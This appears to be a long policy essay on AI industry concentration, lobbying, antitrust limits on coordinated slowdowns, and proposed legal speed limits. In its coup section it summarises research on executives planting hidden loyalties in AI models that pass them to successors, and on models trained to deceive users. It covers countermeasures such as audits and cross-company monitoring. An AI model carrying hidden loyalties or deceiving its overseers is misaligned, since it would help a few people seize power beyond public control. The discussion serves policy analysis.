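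A government that runs its offices and hospitals on one company's model can't easily threaten to switch the model off, so it has to rely on fines. Illinois can fine a large developer up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. A $3 million fine is 0.6 per cent of annual revenue for the smallest company that could owe it, and about 80 minutes of revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion a year.

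In June 2026, the US federal government halted the launch of Anthropic's Fable model because of cybersecurity concerns, according to PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026). Halting the launch would have been harder if dozens of developers had offered similar models. But it was easier because OpenAI's models were about as capable, so Americans could do without Anthropic's for a while. If there were only one developer, the government would have to choose between accepting its model and having no frontier model.

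### What lobbying has achieved

A company with few competitors gains more from favorable rules. If a rule is worth $50 million to an industry of five equal companies, each gains $10 million, and any of them would pay for a $5 million lobbying campaign alone. Among fifty companies, each gains $1 million and would rather let somebody else pay. Vipra and Korinek expect the stakes to be unusually high in AI, because the same few models could be used throughout the economy.

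Frontier developers have increased their lobbying quickly. Anthropic spent at least $50,000 on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2023, when Meta spent $5.1 million, according to Axios' *Tech lobbying watch* (2023). In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic reported $2.11 million, OpenAI $1.53 million and the chip designer Nvidia $2.15 million, all company records, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). The higher total in the headline is from a watchdog group, and the companies used different accounting methods, so the figures aren't exactly comparable. All three companies were still below Google's usual spending of more than $3 million a quarter, reported in UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records* (2026).

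A company's lobbying spending and the topics in its filing don't show which side it took or whether it got its way, according to Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026). The known outcomes are mixed. Leading AI companies tried and failed to persuade Congress to ban state regulation of AI, according to Fakti.bg's *AI firms spend record amounts on lobbying in US* (2026). Vipra and Korinek report that in Europe, Google and Microsoft were among the companies that wanted rules for businesses that use general-purpose models instead of for the models' developers. The European Union regulated the models anyway, with a computing threshold ten times lower than Illinois's.

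The companies got a better result at the White House, where the September accord left them to police themselves. The record spending came in the same quarter, though that doesn't prove one caused the other. Meanwhile, the FTC demanded information from Anthropic and OpenAI about safety incidents and privacy. OpenAI lobbied for antitrust protection for competitors that share information.

Infobae quotes Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI Action, as saying that all the money is on the side of no regulation and no accountability. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute thinks the companies want both to deter regulation and to win government support for their industry. Illinois doesn't fit Steinhauser's description, because OpenAI and Anthropic both supported SB 315 while TechNet objected to its audits. Legislators kept the audits, and only five senators voted against the bill.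 Officials get more than one version of the facts when companies disagree, and each merger makes such disagreement less likely.

Companies may support a weak law to avoid a strong one. On the day the Illinois House passed SB 315, OpenAI published a governance framework designed to match the rules in Illinois, California and New York. Either the states had changed OpenAI's behaviour, or they had put into law much of what it already did. A fair test of capture is whether a law requires anything that the companies were not already doing. SB 315 passes that test because the annual audit was new, although the developers write the plans that the auditors check.

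### Do safety rules protect the incumbents?

Much of the cost of following a rule is the same for large and small companies, and Vipra and Korinek warn that this can entrench monopolies. They mention that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, presented the European Union's privacy law as a template for AI. Some analysts think the law helped large technology companies because those companies could afford to comply.

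If compliance costs F a year and a company has revenue R, it spends F/R of its revenue on compliance. The table uses an invented cost of $5 million.

| Annual revenue | Share spent if everyone must comply | Share spent if only companies above $500 million must comply |
|---|---|---|
| $20 million | 25% | 0 |
| $400 million | 1.25% | 0 |
| $600 million | 0.83% | 0.83% |
| $20 billion | 0.025% | 0.025% |

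People who support such laws mainly reply that a revenue threshold exempts the companies the burden would hurt most. A company that has just crossed the threshold still spends a larger share of its revenue on compliance than an established competitor does, but the difference is less than one percentage point. Supporters can add that Illinois accepts reports developers already publish with their models, if these contain the right information, and lets developers follow an equivalent federal rule instead. OpenAI may have spent $1 billion training GPT-5, so an extra $5 million for audits would hardly determine who can compete with it.

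The reply is weaker for rules that make developers wait for permission. A start-up that spends $20 million a month would need another $60 million to survive a three-month review of its first model. An established company could keep selling its previous model in the meantime. Small companies are less likely to run out of money while they wait if licensing decisions have fixed deadlines, or if only models that fail certain safety tests need a licence.

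Thresholds also miss some dangerous models. A well-funded lab that hasn't sold anything yet would have to report incidents in Illinois, but wouldn't need a safety plan or an audit. The computing threshold has a similar weakness, because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing. If the amount they need halves every eight months, then about 13 months after a model is trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, someone could match it with fewer than 10²⁶. Another bill in the Illinois General Assembly says that smaller companies' models might one day pose a catastrophic risk, and that the state might then need more legislation.

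Lower thresholds would cover more of these models, but also put the cost on smaller companies and give officials more developers to watch. So having a few large developers makes oversight easier only while nobody else can build an equally dangerous model. The best open-weight models are about four months behind the best closed ones, which doesn't leave regulators much time.

### The free-market answer

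Some people reject both a small group of trusted developers and heavy regulation. In *The AI Frontier Must be Fiercely Competitive*, Frazier (2026) argues that an industry stagnates whether a monopoly or a regulator keeps newcomers out. Frazier directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas and is a fellow of the free-market Cato Institute.

His example of a monopoly is Western Union, which came to dominate the American telegraph in the nineteenth century. Americans paid 38 cents to send ten words, while 20 words cost 25 cents in England, about a third as much per word. His example of overregulation is the drug industry, where long trials and reviews protect established companies from small ones. He also draws on W. Kip Viscusi's argument that courts and regulators often treat new risks as worse than familiar ones. A developer that fears this treatment may keep using an accepted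 training method even if a new one would make its models safer.

Frazier wants buyers to have a wide choice of models and to know the risks of each, so he welcomes some disclosure rules, including California's. He also wants governments to release more data, pay for shared research on training and alignment, and offer public computing power to researchers and start-ups. Narechania and Sitaraman also propose publicly owned AI infrastructure, but Frazier's plan includes no breakups, separation or price controls.

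He concedes that having many labs at the frontier may make loss of control or model theft more likely, but he accepts this because he considers the harm from concentration certain and the harm from new technology only potential. Calling the harm from concentration certain is too strong, since Vipra and Korinek point out that a monopolist's lower output could even be beneficial if AI has serious side effects. Customers can also recover from years of expensive telegrams, but perhaps not from an engineered pandemic. Better-informed buyers would do little about risks that fall mostly on other people.

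Another difficulty is that light regulation alone may not keep the frontier open, which is presumably why he asks the government to provide computing power. He himself writes that OpenAI has about 60 per cent of the consumer market for AI services, and that the industry will tend towards concentration as long as progress depends on more data, chips and energy.

### How a few people could seize power

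Some safety researchers fear concentration because of the risk of a coup. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue that a small group, or even one person, could use very capable AI to take over a country, including a democracy. They mean AI that surpasses the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy, persuading people and hacking, far beyond any system available when they wrote.

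Even a dictator needs soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom may refuse an order. If AI systems could replace these people, a president could insist that military robots and automated offices obey him personally. He would need far fewer human supporters, and strikes or civil disobedience might no longer stop him.

A company's chief executive could also prepare a coup in secret. Once AI systems carry out most of the company's research, the executive could tell them to give the next model a hidden loyalty to him. That model would help build its successors and pass the loyalty on. The army might test robots that run on one of these models, find nothing wrong, and put them into service. Davidson and colleagues note that a few battalions have been enough for past coups to succeed when those battalions could keep other forces from intervening. Researchers have already trained models to deceive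 users about the models' aims, but so far this deception is basic and easy to discover.

A plotter might not need loyal robots if he had much better AI than everyone else. He could use it to develop weapons, hack into the army's systems or plan a political campaign. A small lead could become enormous once AI automates AI research. Davidson estimates a 40 per cent chance that the first four months after that point would bring as much progress as three years at recent rates. By then, rival developers' models could be as far apart as GPT-2 and ChatGPT. In the race model by Armstrong and colleagues, a long lead lets a careful developer work more safely, but in this scenario it also gives the developer's bosses time to seize power.

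Davidson and colleagues think the risk is much higher with a single frontier project, though still serious with several. Nobody outside a single project would have the expertise to check its models for hidden loyalties. The government and army would have to buy all their frontier AI from it. Without competitors, it would also have less reason to share its best models with customers. With several projects of similar ability, one company's AI could monitor another's.

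Having more developers also puts more people in a position to attempt a coup. Suppose, for illustration, that each developer's leader has a 2 per cent chance of attempting one. If there is only one developer and its leader would succeed half the time, the risk of a successful coup is 1 per cent. With five developers, the total risk falls to about 0.5 per cent if competition cuts each attempt's chance of success to 5 per cent, but stays at about 1 per cent if competition cuts it only to 10 per cent.

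### Safeguards against a coup

Davidson and colleagues want developers to train models to obey the law and refuse to help with a coup, and to let independent auditors search the models, training data and code for hidden loyalties. They also want security that protects against the company's own senior executives. Different teams would control different stages of development, several people would review all the code, and the company would record a digital fingerprint of each finished model to reveal any later tampering. They want governments to buy military AI from several suppliers and make sure no one person directs enough of it to stage a coup.

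They also recommend contracts that give both the company and the government a veto over especially dangerous uses. Anthropic's dispute with the Trump administration over military use shows a weakness in this idea, because the government quickly turned to OpenAI instead. Having several suppliers protects a government from a disloyal company but also makes it easier to get around one that refuses to help, so a veto works better if every supplier has the same one.

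Illinois's law addresses a little of this through its summaries of risks from internal use and its protection for whistleblowers. But it defines catastrophic risk only as an AI helping with weapons of mass destruction, committing serious crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. A coup directed by a chief executive would not clearly fall under any of these. Davidson and colleagues admit that a powerful leader might remove many of their safeguards while preparing a coup, although one person could not remove all of them.

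### Coups and private power

Antimonopoly scholars worry about the power that companies already have because customers lack alternatives. In Davidson and colleagues' account, a plotter may not need customers. His company could have a small market share and keep its best model to itself, and an antitrust authority that looked only at sales would find nothing wrong. Davidson and colleagues are also more suspicious of governments than most antimonopoly scholars are, because the plotter could be a president or a general. If a country did centralise AI development, Davidson and colleagues would prefer a public-private partnership to nationalisation, with courts, legislators and ideally allied countries overseeing it.

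Their remedies still overlap. Davidson and colleagues recommend "vertical disintegration", which means encouraging separate companies to adapt models and sell access to them, and discouraging AI developers from designing their own chips. This is close to structural separation, but its purpose is to give more people a say over how AI develops. SB 315 could help both groups because it requires privately held large developers to name everyone who owns 5 per cent or more of them. Regulators could use these disclosures to see which cloud companies have stakes in competing labs.

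Davidson and colleagues think breaking up the industry would not be enough, because each new company could still have one boss with unrestricted access to its best model. They want strong independent boards, and they want employees to keep some influence even after AI could replace them. They also want exceptions to equal-access rules. They would usually give wide access to AI that is good at strategy, but would give hacking tools first to the people who defend critical systems. They would not share military AI widely, and would have several government bodies oversee it.

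## Should competing developers be allowed to agree to slow down?

A pacing agreement would keep every frontier developer in business but stop them from competing on speed. Judging by Gan's model, a common rule could remove most of the danger of a race without any mergers. An antimonopoly scholar would call such an agreement a cartel. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind agreed to delay their next models by a year, their customers would have to wait, and the three companies could keep selling old models without fear that a competitor would release something better.

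American law in some ways treats an agreement to slow down more harshly than a merger. Antitrust agencies judge a merger by its likely effects and often allow it, even though it permanently removes a competitor. A court can condemn an agreement to produce less without examining its effects. Two smaller labs that wanted to stop racing each other might therefore find it legally easier to merge than to agree to a six-month pause.

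### What the Sherman Act forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans contracts, combinations and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". Prosecutors can bring criminal charges in the worst cases, and customers can sue for three times their losses.

A plaintiff must first prove an agreement. Developers can legally slow down on their own, even if each does so because it expects the other to. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that parallel behaviour alone is not enough to allege a conspiracy. The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic in the summer of 2026 therefore did not violate Section 1, provided each company decided for itself.

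The agreement also has to be unreasonable, which courts decide in two main ways. They normally treat price fixing, dividing up customers and restricting output as automatically illegal, or illegal per se. The plaintiff doesn't have to show harm to the market, and the companies can't justify the agreement by its benefits. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, which weighs the harm to competition against the benefits. Holland & Knight expect the choice between these two approaches to decide any case about pacing, because a safety argument is unlikely to save an agreement that a court sees as a bare restriction on output.

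The Supreme Court has refused to accept a good cause as a defense for agreements between competitors. In 1978 it ruled against a society of engineers who had agreed not to compete on price for work. The society argued that cheap engineering would lead to unsafe buildings and bridges. The Court answered that Congress had chosen competition, and that a defendant could not argue that competition itself was dangerous. In 1990 it ruled against lawyers in Washington, DC, who had jointly refused to defend poor clients until the city paid them more.

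The engineers' case also limits which benefits count under the rule of reason. They must be benefits to competition, such as a better or cheaper product. A chatbot that gives fewer dangerous answers is a better product for its buyers. But most of the benefit of a pause would go to people who might otherwise die in a catastrophe, whether or not they were customers, and a court might refuse to count that. One of the antitrust experts polled for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) objects to counting such benefits, arguing that weighing competition against other social goals is beyond the agencies' job and expertise, and that allowing it for AI would invite many other exceptions.

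A restriction is not automatically illegal if it is ancillary, meaning that it supports a legitimate joint project. Suppose OpenAI and Google tested each other's unreleased models for knowledge of biological weapons. A promise not to copy anything they learned would probably be ancillary, since neither company would share its model without that promise. But they could run the tests without promising not to train anything larger for a year, so that restriction probably would not be ancillary.

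Congress has given joint research some extra protection. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act (NCRPA) covers companies that contract to run experiments, test products or exchange research results together (Felstead 2025, *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*). Courts have to judge such projects under the rule of reason. If the companies notify the Justice Department and the FTC, they can also limit any damages to the actual loss, so they would owe $100 million instead of $300 million for a project that cost customers $100 million.

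The NCRPA doesn't cover agreements that restrict the marketing, distribution or supply of a product, or exchanges of price and sales information that the project doesn't need. Felstead concludes that the Act would probably cover a shared method for attacking models to find their weaknesses, but might not cover a pause. The Act also protects standards organisations, but not the companies that take part in them.

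### From threat data to speed limits

| Cooperation | Example | Likely treatment | What would add to the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing threat data | One lab warns the others about a trick that gets past safeguards | Usually lawful | Including prices, release dates or business plans |
| Joint safety standards | Labs adopt the same test for dangerous biological knowledge | Rule of reason | Shutting out competitors, or stopping members from doing more |
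| Joint limits on speed | Labs agree not to train above a certain amount of computing power for a year | Possibly illegal automatically | Secret terms, no end date, no joint safety work |

Sharing threat data is legally the safest form of cooperation because the antitrust agencies have already approved something very similar. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC wrote that companies could properly exchange technical information about cyberattacks, and the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 created an antitrust exemption for such sharing. An AI developer that reports a new attack on its safeguards is doing much the same thing. In 2025 six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, announced an information-sharing arrangement through their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum.

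Joint standards need more care because companies can use them to exclude competitors. Makers of steel pipe for electrical wiring once packed a meeting of a fire-safety association with their own supporters to keep plastic pipe out of its model code. They said that plastic was dangerous in a fire, but they also wanted to keep out a cheaper competitor. In 1988, the Supreme Court ruled for a plastic-pipe maker that had sued over this. AI developers could exclude competitors with a safety test that every closed model passes and no open-weight model can, or one that costs $50 million to run. A standard is easier to defend if outsiders help write it and each company remains free to exceed it.

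Felstead sorts four possible forms of an agreement on speed by legal risk, using a scheme that the researchers Alaga and Schuett proposed in 2023, in which developers pause when tests find that a model has dangerous abilities. If each developer decides for itself whether to pause, there is no agreement and little legal risk. If developers sign a contract that obliges all of them to pause, a court may well treat the contract as an automatically illegal limit on output. If a law orders the pause, obeying it doesn't violate antitrust law.

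It is less certain how a court would treat the remaining version, in which each developer would sign separately with the same auditor and pause if the auditor reported that anyone's model had failed. Felstead thinks independent tests with no room for discretion might persuade a court to apply the rule of reason. The Supreme Court did so for college sports in 1984, because teams can't produce a game without agreeing on rules. But it still struck down the limit on televised games, and AI developers can produce models without coordinating.

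Using a shared auditor also wouldn't prevent a court from finding an agreement between labs. Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) reports that in July 2026 a federal appeals court revived a case against Atlantic City casino hotels that had given private data to the same pricing software and largely followed its recommendations. An auditor that told each lab when the others had slowed down could resemble that software, though the case concerned room prices.

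OpenAI's old promise to help a competitor that was close to building AGI has the same problem. OpenAI could decide on its own to stop competing, but Felstead (2026) points out in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* that the competitor would have to agree to the help. The promise could then become an illegal agreement to produce less.

### The request for a waiver

In 2024, Anthropic told a federal agency that regulators should clarify what safety coordination antitrust law allows. The question became a public dispute on 12 September 2026, when Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed three steps. Developers would first let outside evaluators work inside their companies, as federal examiners do at large banks. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on development. Finally, governments would extend the limits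 worldwide.

The first step raises few antitrust problems because each company can take it alone. The second step might require a developer to pass certain safety tests once its model can, for example, break into software with more than a given success rate. According to Holland & Knight, Amodei also suggested limits on training compute, on how companies structure training runs, and on the use of AI to improve AI. He wrote that some of this coordination would need government support, and a footnote mentioned "government mediation or waivers of antitrust restrictions".

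Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk agreed with Amodei's call for a slower pace, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). President Trump dismissed the call two days later, asking when the leaders of an industry had ever wanted regulation that would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy".

Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, suspected instead that the companies wanted to keep competitors out. "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging," he said on 15 September. He had reason to be wary of the combination, because a licensing rule can make it expensive to enter the industry, and an exemption can let the companies already in it stop competing with each other.

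Two antitrust enforcers from the Biden administration also opposed an exemption. In remarks quoted by Mondaq, former FTC chair Lina Khan argued that existing laws cover dangerous and defective products and make no exception for AI. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division, said that companies don't need to coordinate to make safe products and that the law allows legitimate joint work on safety. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a "ruse". They suggest a structure for safety talks to use until Washington has what they consider better leaders.

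The disagreement partly concerns how much the companies are asking for. Amodei's footnote could refer to a waiver for one supervised arrangement, but Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. Kanter's answer works well for threat data and joint testing, but it doesn't explain how developers could agree to limit computing power, the part Amodei thought might need a waiver.

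Stanley Woodward, who oversaw the antitrust division that autumn, offered to discuss particular plans, saying that anyone at a frontier lab with a concern "would get a meeting". The department was also reportedly considering new guidance. In November it set up a Super Intelligence Task Force, named after the administration's new term for AI, under Woodward and another official. The task force issued guidance on 3 December, but on a different subject from what competitors may agree. STL.News' *DOJ AI Compliance Guidance Targets Corporate Risk* (2026) describes it as guidance for prosecutors on how to judge the compliance programmes of companies that build or use AI.

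Congress had taken up the idea before Amodei's essay. Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, had sought an antitrust exemption for AI companies. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year. In answers the U.S. Chamber of Commerce published in mid-November, its experts were still discussing an exemption as something Congress might create.

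On 18 September, six days after the essay appeared and before the government acted, AI subscribers filed a proposed class action against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the company that makes Grok. They accept that AI may be dangerous but claim that the four companies illegally agreed to slow its development. The complaint relies on Amodei's call for coordinated pacing and on other executives' public support for it.

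Agreeing with an essay does not prove an agreement to do what it proposes, so the plaintiffs will need better evidence. By December, OpenAI had gone from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra, which does not suggest that it was slowing down. But even a weak case can make companies cautious. If ten million subscribers could each show a loss of $24, a court would triple the $240 million total to $720 million. The FTC can also act against a company for inviting competitors to collude, even if none accepts, so executives have to be careful how they propose a joint slowdown in public.

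The White House accord of 29 September avoids most of these problems because it requires little collective action. Each of the six signatories can introduce the controls and audits it promised regardless of what the others do, and none has to slow down. If they later agreed to limit the pace of development, the president's approval alone would not protect them from antitrust liability. In the 1930s, oil companies bought up surplus petrol to keep prices high, and later argued that federal officials had known about the purchases and encouraged them. The Supreme Court ruled in 1940 that such informal approval gave the companies no immunity.

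### Can two competitors slow down without an agreement?

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when two companies that care only about profit would slow down by themselves. In their model, each company can change its speed at any time, from zero (a pause) to one (full speed). The level of AI capability that society can handle safely rises at a fixed speed g, which is less than one. Pacing means advancing in step with that level. If either company goes beyond it, both face a risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

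A company's profits grow by α for each unit of capability that it adds and shrink by β for each unit that its competitor adds, with α greater than β. In the simplest version, the disaster risk is a constant rate λ whenever the leader is above the safe level. There are then three possible outcomes:

- Only racing lasts if λ < (1 − g)(α − β).
- Either racing or pacing can last if λ is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α.
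- Only pacing lasts if λ > (1 − g)α.

1 − g is the extra capability that a company gains each year by racing instead of pacing. If both companies race, each one's gains partly cancel the other's, so racing adds (1 − g)(α − β) to the growth of their profits. When that is more than the yearly risk of losing everything, both would earn more by racing together than by pacing together, and no threat will make them slow down. A company that slows down alone gives up more, because its competitor keeps racing, so it will do this only if the risk is above (1 − g)α.

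Suppose α is 25 per cent, β is 20 per cent, and g is 60 per cent, meaning that the safe level rises at 60 per cent of full speed. The lower limit is then 0.4 × 5 = 2 per cent a year and the upper limit is 0.4 × 25 = 10 per cent. If faster safety research raised g to 80 per cent, the limits would fall to 1 and 5 per cent. Faster safety research makes restraint easier in this model because a company then gains less by racing.

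In the middle range, each company's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. Pacing works if each believes that the other will pace and that any departure would set off a permanent race. A company that starts slightly ahead lets the other catch up, and then they advance together. But if they are already far beyond the safe level, the leader prefers to keep racing, because safety would take too long to catch up.

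This is very different from the model by Armstrong and colleagues, in which close races are the most dangerous. In that model, each team decides only once how careful to be and can't respond to the others. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies watch each other continually, so a company that speeds up can expect its competitor to follow.

That threat is weaker when companies can hide their work. Fudenberg and Koh also consider the case where competitors see a company's capabilities only when it releases a model, after a fixed delay. A company can then race in secret for the whole delay and build a lead that its competitor may never close. With the numbers above, a 10 per cent discount rate and a disaster risk of 3 per cent a year, pacing lasts only if hidden progress is revealed within about 21 months. At a risk of 2.5 per cent, it must be revealed within about 11 months. If the risk is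 above the upper limit of 10 per cent, pacing can last however long the delay is, because the companies are afraid enough of the disaster.

Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators inside the labs could shorten the delay. This would make Amodei's first step useful for pacing even if nobody took the second. But the information has to reach competitors, and a private report on a rival's unreleased models is the kind of thing antitrust lawyers tell companies not to exchange. It would be legally safer for the evaluator to publish its findings, or give them to a regulator who could publish a summary. Publication would also let Chinese developers see how far the American labs had got.

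The model covers two companies that agree about the risk, whereas about nine developers are near the frontier and they disagree about the danger. If one lab puts the yearly risk at 1 per cent and the other at 5, the first has no reason to slow down, and the second can't rely on it to do so. The companies in the model also count only their own lost profits as the harm from a disaster. In the example, a 1.5 per cent yearly chance of a catastrophe is too low to stop them from racing, although almost anyone else would find it intolerable. Voluntary restraint is least likely to work when the risk is small enough for shareholders to accept but much too large for the public, and then only a law or a binding agreement could slow the companies down.

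### Car makers that agreed to clean less

Competitors who talk about safety may also agree to provide less of it. In July 2021 the European Commission found that Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group had colluded over technology for cleaning diesel exhaust. The companies' engineers had met regularly between 2009 and 2014 to discuss a system that helps break down harmful nitrogen oxides by injecting a urea solution called AdBlue into the exhaust.

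More AdBlue cleans the exhaust better, but the car then needs a larger tank or more frequent refills. The companies agreed on tank sizes and refill distances, and reached a common understanding of a car's average AdBlue use. Each then knew that the others would not try to win customers with a much cleaner car. The Commission objected that the companies had the technology to clean exhaust better than the law required and agreed not to compete on doing so. It did not find that they had used the cartel to cheat on emissions tests.

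The Commission fined Volkswagen about €502 million and BMW about €373 million. Daimler paid nothing because it had revealed the cartel. The same meetings had also produced useful standards that the Commission told the companies were acceptable, such as a common shape for the AdBlue filler neck and shared quality requirements for the fluid.

American car makers had faced a similar accusation in 1969, when the Justice Department claimed they had conspired to delay pollution controls. They settled without admitting it. These cases support Kanter's view that competition can make products safer, at least when customers or regulators can see the difference.

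AI developers could make the same kind of bargain. They might adopt a common test for dangerous capabilities and quietly agree that nobody would run a stricter one. The companies would save money, and no customer could accuse any of them of doing less than the others. Anthropic's decision to admit outside evaluators put pressure on OpenAI to match it, and such an agreement would have removed that pressure.

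A pacing agreement differs from the car makers' bargain because it limits what the product can do instead of how safe it is. But capability and safety can be hard to separate. A newer model may resist attacks better than the one it replaces, so a delay can keep a less safe product on the market. A developer could also use the extra months to save money instead of testing. An agreement is more credible if it requires companies to spend the time on specific safety work and lets outsiders check that they do.

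### Do developers need a safe harbour?

Felstead wants the government to create safe harbours, rules that tell companies in advance what they may do without being punished. For pauses, he suggests Congress amend the NCRPA to allow limits on output that companies can tie to a specific danger, such as a newly discovered ability. The companies would have to agree on the pause through an open process with a time limit and a way to review it. For information sharing, he favours an exemption like the one for cyber threats. He points to a draft bill from the Law Reform Institute that would still let the Justice Department and the FTC ask a court to stop anticompetitive conduct.

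The agencies could act sooner, without Congress. Felstead wants them to restore the guidelines on competitor collaborations that they withdrew in December 2024 and add a section on AI safety. Ferguson voted against that withdrawal, so he may be open to new guidelines even though he is wary of an exemption. A group of labs could also describe its plan to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, which sets out how the department would probably respond.

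Felstead concedes that most safety cooperation is probably legal already, but argues that uncertainty still discourages it, because lawyers for a company under commercial pressure may advise against the risk. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, they used only models that were already public. Felstead suggests that fear of regulators may have been a reason, though the companies may also have not wanted to show a competitor their next products.

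Most of the experts the U.S. Chamber of Commerce polled rejected an exemption, but many wanted guidance. The Chamber is a business lobby and doesn't name the experts, so their answers are a collection of opinions rather than a representative survey. One warned that some industries had used safety as a cover for anticompetitive standards. Another thought AI would soon make Congress's rules obsolete. A third wanted regulation in advance instead, arguing that the major developers had already shown they lack the incentive to protect the public. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, also thinks existing law leaves developers more room for joint work than the dispute over a waiver suggests.

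On threat data and joint testing, the critics of an exemption have the better argument. The companies already do some of this work, and official guidance would remove much of the remaining legal doubt. The main weakness of guidance is that it doesn't bind private plaintiffs or the states, although a court may find it persuasive. That is a real concern given the September class action, and enforcement can also change with politics. In 2019 the Justice Department investigated Ford, Honda, BMW and Volkswagen after they agreed with California to meet stricter emission limits than the Trump administration wanted. It dropped the case a few months later, but a company considering a joint safety measure would still remember the investigation.

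Guidance is much less useful for an agreement to limit speed. The old guidelines contained a "safety zone" for joint research if at least three other independent efforts could compete with it. With nine developers near the frontier, six could join forces and leave the required three outside, but those three could then overtake them and defeat the slowdown. The safety zone also didn't cover automatically illegal agreements, and the agencies can't change what the Sherman Act prohibits.

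Section 708 of the Defense Production Act might provide a narrower route. It gives companies an antitrust defence for carrying out voluntary agreements that the government has approved for national defence. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used it in 2020 to let medical suppliers coordinate during the pandemic. The attorney general has to find that no arrangement less harmful to competition would achieve the same purpose, and officials supervise the meetings. This process is fairly close to the government mediation that Amodei mentioned. But Congress wrote the law mainly to help industry produce more, so a plan to build AI more slowly might not qualify. The defence also wouldn't protect companies from antitrust action by the European Commission.

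Congress could instead set the limit itself. The Frontier Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in July 2026, would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", WLRN reports. A developer that obeyed such an order would need no waiver. Publicly accountable officials would also set the terms, whereas an exemption would let the companies decide much of the agreement.

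Developers may lobby together for a legal limit, because the Supreme Court has long protected joint appeals to the government, even from competitors who hope to profit from the result. But they can't agree among themselves to follow the limit before it becomes law.

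## Can one policy slow the race and limit private power?

A legal limit on the speed of AI development would need no antitrust waiver, and it would take the decision about pace away from the companies. That makes it an obvious policy for the two camps to agree on, but safety researchers would ask whether developers still gain by hurrying, while antimonopoly scholars would ask who still holds power over people who can't vote them out, take them to court or switch to somebody else.

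### A speed limit in law

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, describe four ways the US government could slow its own developers:

- It could order a temporary pause on improving frontier models.
- It could make each developer spend at least 70 per cent of its computing power on serving outside customers, for example, and 25 per cent on safety research that it publishes.
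- It could restrict which models developers use to automate AI research, perhaps to those that finished training at least nine months earlier.
- It could cap the risk that a company may create, and have outside assessors estimate that risk.

They would start with the pause, which is easiest to enforce, and work towards the risk cap, which they think would be best if a government could run it competently.

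Amodei (2026) followed in November with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which outlines legislation combining risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators with limits on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, he suggested that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build its successor. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic is adopting its own 14-day wait, which may grow.

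The time gained by delaying a new model's use in research depends on how much the model speeds up that research. Suppose a lab needs 180 days to build the next model with its old one, and 90 days with its new one. A 14-day wait before using the new model, as Anthropic's present rule requires, would stretch the 90 days to 97. A 60-day wait would stretch them to 120, and a 90-day wait to 135. Under a nine-month rule, the new model couldn't help, and the lab would need the full 180 days.

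The rule on computing power could do much more. A developer that gives 70 per cent of its computing power to customers and 25 per cent to safety has only 5 per cent left for capability research. In Gan's model, holding all three labs to 5 per cent lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 40 per cent, before counting any extra safety research. The rule also partly answers the complaint that a slowdown is a cartel, because companies would have to keep serving customers with the models they already had.

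The design of a speed limit also affects who leads the market. If every lab has to cut research by the same proportion, their order probably won't change. A ceiling on capability holds back only the labs that reach it, so the others can catch up. Antimonopoly scholars might welcome that. But when the government raised the ceiling, several labs would resume the race from the same point, which is the most dangerous position in the race model by Armstrong and colleagues.

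A risk cap has a similar complication. Lifland and colleagues give the example of limiting each company to a 1 per cent existential risk per month. One company at that limit would create a risk of about 11 per cent over a year, and five companies with independent risks would create about 45 per cent. A government could instead cap the industry's total risk and divide it among companies, but each new company would then reduce the others' allowances, which would give established companies a new reason to lobby against entry.

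Limiting the speed of AI development leaves companies with the wealth and customers they already have, and the companies may also write much of the law. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts the warning in Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* that commercial incentives can start a race to the bottom, but he doesn't want the industry to regulate itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A company in the lead could easily favor a rule that froze everyone's position.

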